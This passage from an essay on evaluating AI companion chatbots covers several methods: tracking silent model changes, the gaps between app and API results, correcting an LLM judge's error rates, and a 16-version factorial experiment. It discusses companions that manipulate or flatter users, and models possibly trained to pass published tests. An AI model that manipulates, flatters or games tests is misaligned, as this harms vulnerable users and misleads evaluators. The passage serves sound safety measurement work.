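Services can also change their models without telling anyone. Testers should record the date, country, subscription, chat style and settings, and test competing products over the same days. Repeating a small, fixed set of conversations every week would help show when a product had changed. These conversations are best kept private, because companies could train on them. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld the longer conversations. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the two lowest rates of broken rules on both sets, which suggests their developers hadn't simply trained them to pass the published test.

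When a product has both an app and a developer interface, the two may give different results. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three. Anthropic said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, but the testers said they got comparable results on the web.

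Repeating the test on the web was the right response, and the result weakens Anthropic's explanation, but it is evidence only about questions like these. An answer about a registration deadline depends mostly on what the model knows or can look up, whereas a reply to someone in crisis may depend on a filter that runs only in the app. Someone testing a companion should therefore repeat the most dangerous conversations in the app itself, even if it is much cheaper to run the rest through the developer interface.

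The tester also needs to save text as it appears on screen, because a filter may remove a reply only after the user has had time to read it. The tester could show how often this happens by reporting separate rates for harmful text that appeared at any time and harmful text that stayed on screen.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Few research teams can read tens of thousands of replies, so most use an LLM judge. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 of these judges on 2,123 real Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit as screenshots. Each judge sorted the conversations into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to about 86% for GPT-4o.

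The judges' false-alarm rates differed even more. The lowest was 3% of the harmless conversations, and the highest was 90%, for Mistral-medium-3. In one harmless conversation, Replika and the user acted out an escape from a group planning a human sacrifice, and some judges labelled it physical aggression. Manipulation is a major concern about companions, but every judge was correct on fewer than 80% of the conversations it labelled as manipulation.

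These error rates don't apply to companion conversations in general, because Ren and colleagues included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. Most of the screening models had therefore wrongly flagged the 465 harmless ones. One person labeled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the judges' answers, which may have made the judges look more accurate. The labels also count sexual conversation, which makes up about 48% of the set, as harmful even when the user enjoyed it.

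If a tester knows a judge's error rates, a standard formula can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

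Juneja and Lomidze's judge marked 15.2% of Replika's replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's as harmful. On 250 Replika exchanges that people had also labelled, the judge was right 86.8% of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its sensitivity and specificity were both 86.8% on both services. Replika's true rate would then be

(0.152 + 0.868 − 1) / (0.868 + 0.868 − 1) ≈ 2.7%

and Character.AI's would be about 31%. Character.AI's replies would be harmful about 11 times as often as Replika's, rather than a little over twice as often.

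However, the 86.8% is overall accuracy, which doesn't separate false alarms from missed harm. Replika's true rate could be anywhere from 2.0%, if the other 13.2% of judgments were all false alarms, to 28.4%, if they were all harmful replies that the judge missed. The original 15.2% would be exactly right if the two kinds of error were equally common.

Using error rates from another study doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5 judged Replika's replies, and a later version, GPT-5.4, wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless conversations in AICompanionBench. A judge with that false alarm rate would have flagged about 26% of Replika's replies even if none had been harmful, but GPT-5 flagged only 15.2%.

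Even error rates from the same study can mislead if they combine different kinds of product. With the judge's error rates from Wei and colleagues' 16-platform test, the formula raises the platforms' rate from 65.1% to about 67%, but lowers the general models' rate from 17.7% to slightly below zero. Since a negative rate is impossible, the judge probably raised fewer false alarms on general models than on the mix of answers the researchers checked, though the sample may also have been too small to measure the judge's errors precisely.

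The judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. In a check by Huang and colleagues, it matched human verdicts 97.5% of the time for invented personal details but only 70% of the time for flattery. Two people judging the same replies for flattery agreed 90% of the time, so the rule's vagueness can't fully explain the judge's poor performance.

The best solution is for people to check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each product, with the character card and earlier messages in front of them. This gives the true rate without borrowing anyone else's error rates:

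true rate = share flagged × share of flagged replies that are harmful + share not flagged × share of unflagged replies that are harmful

Suppose the judge flagged 15.2% of replies, and people found that half of those were harmful, along with 6.6% of the rest. The true rate of harmful replies would be 0.152 × 0.5 + 0.848 × 0.066, or about 13.2%. Checking the unflagged replies matters because a judge that misses subtle manipulation will otherwise make a manipulative product look safe.

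### An experiment that would separate the causes

A test that gets all of this right can show how often a product fails but not why. To separate the causes, researchers could start with one model and build versions with every combination of four features.

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A character card at every turn | Ordinary assistant instructions |
| Engagement training | Training that rewards longer chats | The same amount of training for another goal, such as accuracy |
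| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | A fresh start each session |
| Filters | Software screens messages and replies | No screening |

Testing every combination of four features, each present or absent, takes 2⁴ = 16 versions. The same simulated users would talk to all of them. The effect of a persona would be the average unsafe rate of the eight versions with a persona, minus the average of the eight without. Fine-tuning of any kind can weaken refusals, so the versions without engagement training need to be fine-tuned on something else. The researchers should also test several characters, since one friendly persona couldn't represent both a villain and a therapist.

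If the average unsafe rate is about 30%, it takes about 1,300 conversations with a feature and 1,300 without it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Every conversation counts towards all four comparisons, so about 2,640 conversations would be enough, or 165 per version. That is less than three times the size of MIRROR-Eval.

The features may also affect each other. If a persona raised the unsafe rate from 10% to 30% without filters but only from 5% to 8% with them, the average effect of 11.5 points would describe neither situation. Detecting an interaction as small as 5 points would take roughly four times as many conversations as detecting an average effect of that size. The extra conversations may still be worthwhile, because a company needs to know whether its filters make a risky persona acceptable.

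The simulated user has to stay the same across versions. When Liao, Li and colleagues changed only the model playing the user, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the unsafe rate rose from 5.1% to 18.7%. They used Gemini for their main test because it drew out the most failures, so their results are closer to a stress test than to ordinary use. Failures in simulated dialogues may also differ from those in real ones. A filter they trained on the simulated failures had an F1 score of 77 out of 100 on new simulated dialogues, but only 42 and 59 on two sets of real companion conversations.

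Other researchers have done parts of this experiment. Lu and colleagues varied the persona, Ibrahim and colleagues the tone of the training data, and Kirk and colleagues the memory. Liao, Li and colleagues could add a useful comparison with little extra work by rerunning their 1,300 scenarios without the character cards. Companies' filters are harder to study because outsiders can't turn them off to see what they block.

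Researchers could build all 16 versions from an open model. This would show which features are worth worrying about and whether they make each other worse, but it wouldn't measure Character.AI's unsafe rate. Character.AI could run a more realistic test with its own cards, memory tools and filters.

Simulated users can't show whether a reply hurts anyone, so some questions require real people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) shows how to isolate one feature in such a study. Some participants talked to an AI that supported their views and others to one that stayed neutral, but both AIs had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Two of the experiments added an AI that challenged people's views.

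Companion companies can run this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. Chai, which has already tested reward models on its users this way, could introduce a new crisis referral to half of them first and measure whether more people in that half open the helpline link.
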